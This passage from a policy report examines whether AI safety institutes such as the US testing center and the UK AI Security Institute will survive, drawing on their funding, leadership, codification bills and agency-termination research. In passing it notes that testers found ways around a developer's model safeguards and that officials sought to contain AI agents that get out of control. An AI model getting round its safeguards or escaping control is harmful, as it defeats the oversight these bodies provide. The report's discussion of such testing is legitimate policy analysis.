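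Some officials thought Burns was removed because of the administration's bitter dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A government could also reasonably worry about a tester with ties to a company whose models he has to judge, but the dispute is the likelier explanation, since the administration could have handled a conflict of interest by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic's models.

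His replacement, Chris Fall, was a politically safer choice. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and earlier worked at the White House science office. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why. Straight Arrow News counted him as the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head of the center, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Like Guyford Stever in 1973, he had two demanding jobs at once. AP reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff, though it did not say how many.

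### Did the center stop publishing?

In the spring of 2026, the White House began restricting what the center made public. The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. By May 11 the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on model testing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is no report that the agreements ended.

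Trump signed that order on June 2. It asks companies to submit advanced models to the government for testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Soon afterward, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The center could still test models and advise other agencies.

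The center still published at least one assessment after officials reportedly imposed the halt. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the halt had reportedly begun. The assessment was out by July, when NDTV mentioned it in a report on Fall's resignation. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, whose weaknesses the administration had reason to publicize, or made a single exception. An exemption seems more likely, because the center's duties give special weight to rivals' models and nobody reported that officials had lifted the halt.

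AP wrote on November 8 that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which members of Congress and their staff had been asking about since August. On November 24, NIST released the center's draft guide on measuring uplift, or how much AI systems help users carry out tasks. So the halt seems to have applied mainly to assessments of particular models, not guidance on testing them. The assessments are probably the greater loss for outsiders, who can use them to compare models or check developers' claims.

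The administration has a plausible reason for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model can hack computers might help someone use it to hack. That is a weaker reason for keeping the testing rules secret. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by its summer deadline but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House refused to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement. The refusal letter came from Cairncross's office.

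### Secure but sidelined

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued in July 2026 that the center "isn't under threat" but that the administration had sidelined it. Its main example was the Commerce Department's June order that Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The center seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. But according to Transformer, senior officials and outside business leaders fought over the decision, and the center's results had little influence on it.

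A national security memo in June also left out the center, though it discussed AI threats and named security officials. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the center. Some administration officials complained that the June order had assigned a new group work the center was already doing.

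The White House describes this as an effort by the whole government. A spokeswoman said that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. This defense is reasonable up to a point, because export decisions involve questions of diplomacy and trade that a measurement laboratory can't settle, and security agencies may know things about foreign hackers that the center doesn't. Officials also often overrule their advisers. The more serious concern is that the officials who decided may hardly have considered the test results.

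There is fairly good evidence that the center was secure. No senior official had publicly proposed closing it, and OpenAI was lobbying to preserve its role. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government.

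But being sidelined could put the center at risk. The people who described the publication halt in June thought it had put the center's future in jeopardy. If a security agency builds its own testing team, a later administration could say that the center duplicates that team's work, and duplication was the official reason for closing OTA. Transformer made its judgment before Fall resigned and Trump created a new White House group on AI, so the center's position was less settled by the end of the year.

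### The money

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That came out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, according to a letter from 26 organizations to House appropriators, published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The center also had a $10 million loan to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan brought the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

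The loan was meant mainly to help federal agencies adopt AI safely, which is only part of the center's duties. It covered spending only through September 2026. In November, AP still reported the center's annual funding as $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
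| About $15 million | Fiscal 2026 funding, including half of the loan |
| $20 million | Amount in the House codification bill |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited center |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center able to do everything asked of it |
| $100 million | Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor |

The estimates of $26 million and $84 million come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated the cost of staff, computing and contracts for each task that Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given the center. The largest item, at $24.6 million, was developing tests and standards. IFP estimated that one technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the center's appropriation would pay for fewer than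 30 people, even if it spent nothing on computing power.

IFP has a stake in the answer, since it signed the letter asking Congress for more money. The higher estimate also depends on treating every task in the Action Plan as essential, although the plan is not legally binding. The lower estimate is easier to defend, because the administration requested nearly the same amount in its own budget. Obernolte, a California Republican, acknowledged that his $100 million was imprecise, saying in June that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

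The center is small partly because of Congress, but NIST could also have given it more money. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that its managers can move roughly 70 percent of it between projects. Doubling the center's budget would have taken about 1 percent of the account. Any such transfer would have taken money from NIST's other laboratories, which may be why nobody announced one.

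### What the codification bills would fix

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law for the first time. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in late June 2026. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. The table is based on a June 16 draft of the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

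| Problem | What the bill would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The commerce secretary can close or remake the center | Establish it in law | The law would expire after five years |
| The budget is small | Authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Congress would still have to appropriate the money |
| Directors leave or lose the job quickly | Require the secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months | No fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
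| Officials leave the center out of decisions | Give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy, and a direct line to the National Security Council | Nobody would have to follow the center's advice |
| Officials stopped assessments from coming out | Let the director publish them | No duty to publish; information from a company would need the company's consent |
| Companies pay more | Allow up to 15 expert hires outside the usual hiring and pay rules | Pay could not exceed the vice president's salary |

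Transformer argued that such a law would help protect the center from political influence and attract staff by making it more stable. The protection from political influence would only be partial. A secretary could no longer abolish the center with a press release, but the law would not have stopped him from removing Burns after four days. He could also choose a director who preferred not to publish. The bill's most useful protection against sidelining is probably the center's place in White House discussions, because the center could cite the law when officials left it out. Officials could still wait to invite the director until after they had made up their minds.

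The bill would also keep the center's role advisory. Agreements with developers would stay voluntary, and no government could use the information a developer supplied under an agreement to regulate that developer. These terms would make companies more willing to share their models, but would leave the center unable to act if a company refused.

In June, Obernolte offered an amendment to authorize $100 million for the center, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman said he thought the center might need even more than the amendments proposed, but he did not want to endanger the bill, according to a statement from the House Science Committee Republicans. The danger, according to Transformer, came from a House procedural rule that barred the bill from authorizing more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

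Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million and move the center out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. This would give the center some of the authority it lacks. Companies have little reason to oppose the center now, but the bill would give them one. The draft would override state AI laws too broadly for most Democrats, and it had little chance of passing in 2026.

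Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, Defense or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's main job, promoting business, conflicts with testing businesses' products for danger. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the center within the department.

By early December 2026 neither bill had become law, and there was no report that H.R. 9363 had left committee. Either bill will have to start again in the next Congress if it does not pass before this one ends on January 3. The annual defense bill may offer a faster route, since an earlier one included the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend. But according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the AI provisions that lawmakers were trying to add in November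 were about chip exports.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help the center. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, would normally become its chair, and she said in June that she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million. In October she complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Committee chairs can usually issue subpoenas, so the department would find it harder to ignore her.

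Trahan was also reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. The reported changes concern state laws, safety incidents and audits, not the center. H.R. 9363 had avoided a partisan dispute in committee because it required so little. Codifying the center could still become a partisan issue if Democrats attach it to rules that Republicans oppose, even though a new House AI caucus has members from both parties.

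### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, so it overlaps with most of the center's work. The group is temporary and does not replace the center's testing staff.

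Two former officials told AP anonymously that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. AP does not identify the office, which may or may not be the Force. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief on the Force treats model safety as a matter for secrecy, at the expense of privacy and consumer protection. Others told AP that being closer to Trump might bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since closeness to the president also left the White House science office dependent on his favor.

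The Force could also shift some of the center's work to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let AI companies set up an organization to regulate themselves on safety and security standards. In late September, leading developers had already promised the White House to evaluate their own models, hire outside auditors and involve their boards. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would then play.

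Unlike private auditors, whose access a company can limit and whom it can stop hiring, the center doesn't depend on developers for its income. But its agreements with companies are also voluntary, so a company can leave them. The center's clearer advantage is that it can bring in experts from other agencies and test models in classified settings, which few private auditors could do. This would matter most if the White House wanted the center to be its own source of technical evidence, separate from the companies.

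The Force's recommendations should arrive in early 2027, soon after Democrats take control of Congress. The administration can then extend the group or transfer its work. The center would be an obvious place for the work on testing and standards, but in 2026 the White House repeatedly preferred its security officials to the center.

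## The UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts elsewhere

The UK's AI Security Institute does much the same work as the US center and also has no founding law, but it has about eight times the center's annual appropriation, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, listens to it. In late November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and named the institute as his source, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

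### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

Labour took power in July 2024 and kept the institute. On February 14, 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, as AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* records. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader, though the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of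 speech. The US center changed similarly four months later.

The institute began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* called it a DSIT directorate in June 2025, meaning a section of the department with no separate legal existence. When Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

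The institute therefore outlasted its parent department and ended up closer to the prime minister. Arthur Carty's science office in Canada had moved further from the prime minister there before it closed. Even so, Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the breakup of DSIT "a big mistake".

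### Money and staff

The institute's funding plan runs to March 2030. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year for four years, to "maintain current operations". A flat £60 million would buy less each year as prices rose. The department also described its figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money away from programs that fell short of its expectations.

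In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't say over how many years. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The announcement calls the money "additional", which suggests that the earlier plan remained in place after DSIT ended.

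The plan extends past the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. A new government could cancel it, and Parliament still approves spending every year. But a British government with a majority can normally get its spending through Parliament, so staff have a better idea of next year's budget than their American counterparts do.

The size of the institute's staff is less clear. The institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff, and in July 2026 Transformer put its total staff at more than three times the US center's. Transformer also put its funding at almost six times the center's. That ratio is lower than AP's because Transformer counted the center's temporary loan.

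### The law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Before renaming the institute, the government also told a Commons committee that it would place the institute "on a statutory footing" and soon consult on legislation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

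No such bill had appeared by December 2025, when a Labour politician complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) that other priorities had delayed it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Burnham by September 2026. A backbencher had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it had no government support and little chance of passing.

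Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that he would consider a law requiring tests before release if one proved necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In October he promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents. As he described them, the amendments would not change the institute's legal status.

Parliament's committees have asked for something different from the original promise. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a September 2026 proposal for a single AI oversight body, established by law, that could impose sanctions. In November the Commons business committee called for a regulator that could halt dangerous training or block a model's release. The committee wanted it to be separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House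 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Like the US center under H.R. 9363, the institute would stay advisory, which should keep companies willing to share their models. But a separate regulator would need its own technical staff, so the institute could be accused of duplicating work, as OTA was. Making the institute itself the regulator, the LabourList article's preferred option, would remove this risk but give developers a reason to want the institute weakened.

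The delay in passing the promised law has probably harmed the institute less than the promise suggests. As in Canada, a government with a majority could repeal such a law, although the House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year. The law would have done more to secure the institute's access to models, if it had required companies to provide it.

### What protects the institute now

The institute's links to the security services are probably its best protection. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In October 2026 the government asked the two bodies and the culture and digital department to find ways to contain AI agents that get out of control. A minister who wanted to close the institute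 would have to explain to the security agencies which body would take over this work.

The institute's closeness to the prime minister is useful but more fragile. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI in July 2026. Burnham has since promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish proposals for international standards, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Cutting the institute during that year would be embarrassing. A later prime minister might see the institute as Burnham's project, much as Carty's office was Martin's.

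The institute survived a change of governing party, which Carty's office did not, and Labour gave it several more years of money. Industry supports it too. The technology trade body techUK had asked for a larger budget for the institute, and its *Budget Bytes* called the October increase "a welcome win". This support has yet to be tested by findings that cost a British company money. The parties that might govern after 2029 may also see the institute differently.

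The institute has been less attentive to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter of September 7, 2026, that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. This is a small matter, and the same committee later praised the institute's expertise. But OTA had few defenders outside the committees it served, and British MPs cannot even order a study from the institute.

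### The problem of access

Losing access to models is a more immediate danger than closure, because the institute cannot test a model that its developer withholds. Companies agreed at the 2023 summit to share unreleased models voluntarily. Computer Weekly reported that by 2024 a Commons committee was "concerned" by suggestions that they had not shared them.

Access later improved, and the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their 2026 launch and found ways around their safeguards. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords objecting that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The complaint is a little unfair to the testers, since developers can use such findings to repair a model before or after its release, but it does show that the institute's findings are not binding.

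In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also told the US center to stop publishing its assessments. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

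De Zoete had already told MPs that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to some American organizations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model.

On October 12 Narayan said that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The September reports, however, had named OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is less clear whether the institute was receiving their newest models by then.

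A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require a company to submit any model it sells in the UK, but it would have more trouble reaching a model that an American company keeps in the US on its own government's advice. The institute could therefore lose much of its function because of a US government decision, even if it kept its budget, staff and place in the Cabinet Office.

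### Six other bodies

The table below compares five national institutes and the EU's AI Office. Most of the amounts are those governments announced at launch, and the staff figures are for 2025, so current figures may differ. A dash marks a figure that is not well established.

| Body and starting date | Founding instrument | Host | Money | Staff | Change of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, November 2024 | Government decision | Industry department | C$50 million over five years | — | None known |
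| Japan, February 2024 | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | — | About 30 | None known |
| South Korea, November 2024 | Government decision; in the AI Basic Act since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | — | About 30 planned | None known |
| Singapore, May 2024 | Government designation | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the university's Digital Trust Centre, from 2022 | — | The existing centre took on the institute's title |
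| India, January 2025 | Ministry decision, under a program the cabinet had approved | Electronics and IT ministry, working through universities | About 200 million rupees for the program's work on safe AI | — | None known |
| EU AI Office, early 2024 | European Commission decision; powers from the AI Act | European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 | None known |

Governments created all five national institutes by executive action, and most are much smaller than the British one. South Korea is the only one of the five countries known to have written its institute into law. The act allows the science minister to run such an institute but does not seem to require it, so the institute's position is similar to that of a discretionary advisory committee in the US.

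Most of the institutes also depend on a host that existed before them. The host can absorb them easily, but staff may lose less if it does. If Singapore dropped the institute title, for example, researchers at the host university could continue much of the same work.

### Why the EU office is different

The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, months before the AI Act became law. The office now enforces the act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission, working through the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

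The AI Office is therefore mainly a regulator, although it also gives technical advice. A company can stop cooperating with the UK institute at any time, but it must cooperate with the AI Office to keep selling its model in the EU.

The Commission could still rename the office or merge it into another part of its administration, but somebody would have to take over the enforcement work, because only the European Parliament and the EU's member governments can change the act. The office's function is therefore much better protected than the function of any national institute discussed here. However, developers facing large fines also have more reason to lobby against it.

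### The international network

The institutes agreed to form a network after a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members have run joint tests to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name describes the joint testing fairly well and suits an American government that dislikes the word "safety". The network has no treaty and no power over its members, so it can't protect a member from that member's own government. Burnham has chosen the G20 for negotiations between governments.

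No member's institute appears to have closed or merged with another body by late 2026, though the British and American institutes have been renamed. But the membership list is a poor guide to whether institutes have survived, because Australia joined a year before it announced an institute, and the French institute coordinates existing agencies and is not a separate legal body.

The institutes are also very young. The British and American bodies and the six in the table have a combined age of about 20 years. Even if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of closing in any given year, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that none had closed by now.

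## What predicts whether an expert body survives

Political scientists who have counted agency closures, mostly in the United States, find that agencies close fairly often. Agencies with a founding law or regulatory duties tend to last longer, and American agencies are more likely to close after their political opponents win power. But the main American studies leave out purely advisory bodies, so their results apply only indirectly to science advisers.

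### How often agencies end

Scholars long believed that government agencies almost never die, and Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, largely agreed. He examined more than 400 units of the federal executive departments that existed in 1923 or 1973. About 15 percent of those that existed in 1923 no longer existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method missed every agency created and closed between those years. Kaufman also looked only at cabinet departments, where agencies may be unusually durable.

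Lewis instead followed 426 administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the US Government Manual, the official directory. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. His article incorrectly gives the share as 62 percent, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count agencies that were only renamed or moved whole to another department. The definition matters when one agency absorbs another. After the 1994 election, Republicans wanted to close three science agencies in the Interior Department: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the US Geological Survey. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs, according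 to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). The Geological Survey survived and took over most of the staff and functions of the National Biological Service, which Lewis counts as ended.

By this definition, the US AI testing center survives despite its two new names. It would probably not have been in Lewis's sample, though, because he left out offices too small to be listed in the Manual. He also excluded research agencies and bodies whose only function was advisory. OTA was one of the few science advisers he included, and he counted it as having ended in 1995 even though its founding act is still law.

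### Age, politics and money

An old theory holds that agencies become less likely to be closed every year, because they gain allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested it on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. They argued that politicians can't know how well a new agency will perform, and learn mostly from occasional scandals and failures. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for more evidence. They therefore expected the risk of closure to start low, rise as evidence builds up, and fall once the worst agencies have gone.

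The data roughly fit this prediction. The risk was highest between the second and fifth years and lower in most later ones. The evidence for the early rise is weak, since the difference between the first and fifth years is only just significant at the 10 percent level. If the pattern holds for AI safety institutes, the British and American ones, which turned three in November 2026, are now at about the age of highest risk.

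Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal closures. They left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, which they thought were rare. This omission matters more for advisory bodies than for most agencies. By their measure, Australia's Climate Change Authority would count as a full survivor in 2017, when it had nine staff.

In his 2002 article, Lewis used a Cox model to estimate how much each circumstance multiplies an agency's yearly risk of ending. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Agencies were most vulnerable when one party had created them with full control of the government and the other party then won full control. Lewis estimated that this raised the risk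 by 236 percent, to more than three times as high.

Government bodies can also close while the party that created them is in power. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organizations created in 1933–36, during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and 83 percent of the others closed while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. Some had finished their work. Organizations set up for Depression relief lasted about eight years on average.

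Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. They suggest this is because closing an agency costs money in the short run, through severance pay and the transfer of programs. The result weakened when they controlled for the number of new agencies the government was creating at the time.

British governments seem to behave differently. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) followed 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Heavily indebted governments and right-wing governments closed more of them. A change of governing party made no difference, which is surprising because a new British government with a majority can close almost any body it likes. One possible reason is that investors and the public would have less trust in a government's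 commitments if it abolished the bodies set up to keep them.

But a new minister may matter even when a new party does not. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that had attracted a lot of media attention. How well an agency had met its performance targets made no measurable difference. Executive agencies mostly deliver services, though, and the UK AI Security Institute would not have been in either British sample, because it is part of a department.

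### Hazard rates and a four-year posting

A body's hazard rate, its yearly chance of ending, gives an estimate of its chance of lasting through a four-year posting. The body has to survive each year in turn, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. At a hazard rate of 5 percent, the result is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent.

If a hostile government takes office and the hazard triples to 15 percent for one of those years, the chance of lasting the whole posting falls to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 73 percent. Lewis estimated a slightly larger increase in hazard for a complete change of party control.

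| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting four ordinary years | Chance if the hazard triples for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 92 percent | 88 percent |
| 5 percent | 81 percent | 73 percent |
| 10 percent | 66 percent | 51 percent |

One bad year matters much more for a body that was already at risk. If a body normally has a 2 percent chance of closing each year, one bad year lowers its chance of lasting four years by about 4 percentage points. The drop is about 15 points if the normal yearly chance is 10 percent.

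Past closures give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Dividing the number of closures by the number of agency-years (one agency existing for one year) gives the average yearly risk of closure. The table also includes federal advisory committees, based on Bloomberg Law's closure figures and a total of about 1,000 committees.

| Sample | Closures | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman: US agencies alive in 1923, followed for 50 years | About 15 percent of the agencies | 0.3 percent |
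| Lewis: US agencies created 1946–97 | 251 in 6,477 agency-years | 3.9 percent |
| Carpenter and Lewis: the same data without temporary agencies | 227 in 6,216 agency-years | 3.7 percent |
| Boin and colleagues: organizations created 1933–36 | 47 in 1,854 agency-years | 2.5 percent |
| US advisory committees, average year from 1997 to 2024 | 39 of about 1,000 | About 4 percent |
| US advisory committees, fiscal 2025 | About 160 of about 1,000 | About 16 percent |

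The committee figures are probably the most useful for predicting whether an advisory body survives, because these committees only advise. In ordinary years their annual risk of termination was close to the risk in Lewis's data, so leaving them out may not have distorted his overall rate much. In 2025 their risk was about four times as high as in an ordinary year. A committee that faced three ordinary years and one like 2025 would have about a 74 percent chance of surviving all four.

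These averages hide large differences between bodies. In 2025, for instance, the hazard was probably near 40 percent for discretionary committees and much lower for those that Congress required.

### Does a founding law protect a body?

Bodies founded by law usually last longer, but the law may not be the reason. Congress may pass laws mainly for bodies that already have strong support, and that support may keep them open. A law may also create support. Lewis points out that an agency with a statute has natural allies on both the committee that authorized it and the committee that funds it, while an agency created by executive action has them only on the funding committee.

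If the law itself protects expert bodies, codifying an AI safety institute would help it survive even if it were unpopular. If support explains the pattern instead, the institute would need to win that support with or without a law, and a law passed with little enthusiasm would add little protection.

Simple comparisons give conflicting results. Kaufman found no difference in survival between statutory and executive bodies, while Lewis found in 2002 that agencies created by statute were about half as likely as other agencies to end in a given year. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, ran a stricter test on 423 agencies, 42 percent of which had founding laws. He controlled for each agency's function, whether it was temporary, whether it had its own budget line, and whether government was divided when it was created. A founding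 law still raised an agency's chance of surviving 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 points.

This makes it less likely that the effect merely reflects what an agency does or the politics of the year it began, but popularity could still explain it. Lewis acknowledged that the ideal measure would be an agency's support among the people it served, but he had no such measure.

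Carpenter and Lewis's results suggest that legal protection isn't the only thing that helps an agency survive. Their estimates imply that an agency created by statute had about 35 percent of the yearly risk of being abolished that an agency created by a president's executive order had, while one created by a department's own order had about 68 percent. A departmental order is legally at least as easy to undo as a president's, so legal protection can't explain why the departments' agencies lasted longer. Those agencies may have been less closely identified with a particular president. The US AI testing center, which was created by a department and outlasted President Biden's AI order, fits this explanation.

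Boin and colleagues reduced the problem in another way, by studying organizations that all began under the same president, with the same party controlling Congress, during the same economic crisis. Those created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, compared with 22.8 years for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order averaged only 8.5 years. But neither effect was statistically significant after they controlled for other differences.

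That result is weaker evidence against founding laws than it may seem. The paper stresses that its estimates are imprecise because only 47 organizations ended in 1,854 agency-years of data. The margin of error extends about as far as the halving of risk that Lewis found.

A study of 63 organizations gives reason for caution about designing a body to last. Organizations run by a board or commission were at higher risk of termination than others for about the first six and a half years and at lower risk afterward. An official expiry date had no measurable effect on how long an organization lasted, though only 11 of the 63 had one. The five-year expiry date in H.R. 9363, the bill to codify the US center, may therefore threaten the center's survival less than it appears to.

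None of these studies fully separates the protection a law gives a body from the effect of the support that got the law passed. The 2004 article comes closest for a large and varied sample, while the study of Roosevelt's agencies better controls for the politics surrounding their creation. Together, they suggest that the law itself gives a body some protection, but less than the simple comparisons imply.

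Much also depends on who wants to close the body. Lewis argues that agencies insulated from the president last longer partly because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants. OTA was well insulated from presidents, with a founding law, a place in the legislative branch and no White House review of its budget, but Congress closed it.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases. "Sponsor" means the part of government that housed the body or received most of its advice.

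| Body | Founding instrument | Sponsor | Years alive | Who ended it, and how | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | President's decision | President | 1957–1972 | Nixon accepted resignations and named no replacements | Similar panel, PCAST, since 1990 |
| Office of Science and Technology | Reorganization plan | President | 1962–1973 | Nixon, by another reorganization plan | As OSTP in 1976, by statute |
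| President's Committee on Science and Technology | Statute | President | 1976–1978 | Carter, by reorganization plan | Similar panel, PCAST, since 1990 |
| OTA | Statute | Congress | 1972–1995 | Congress, by defunding | No |
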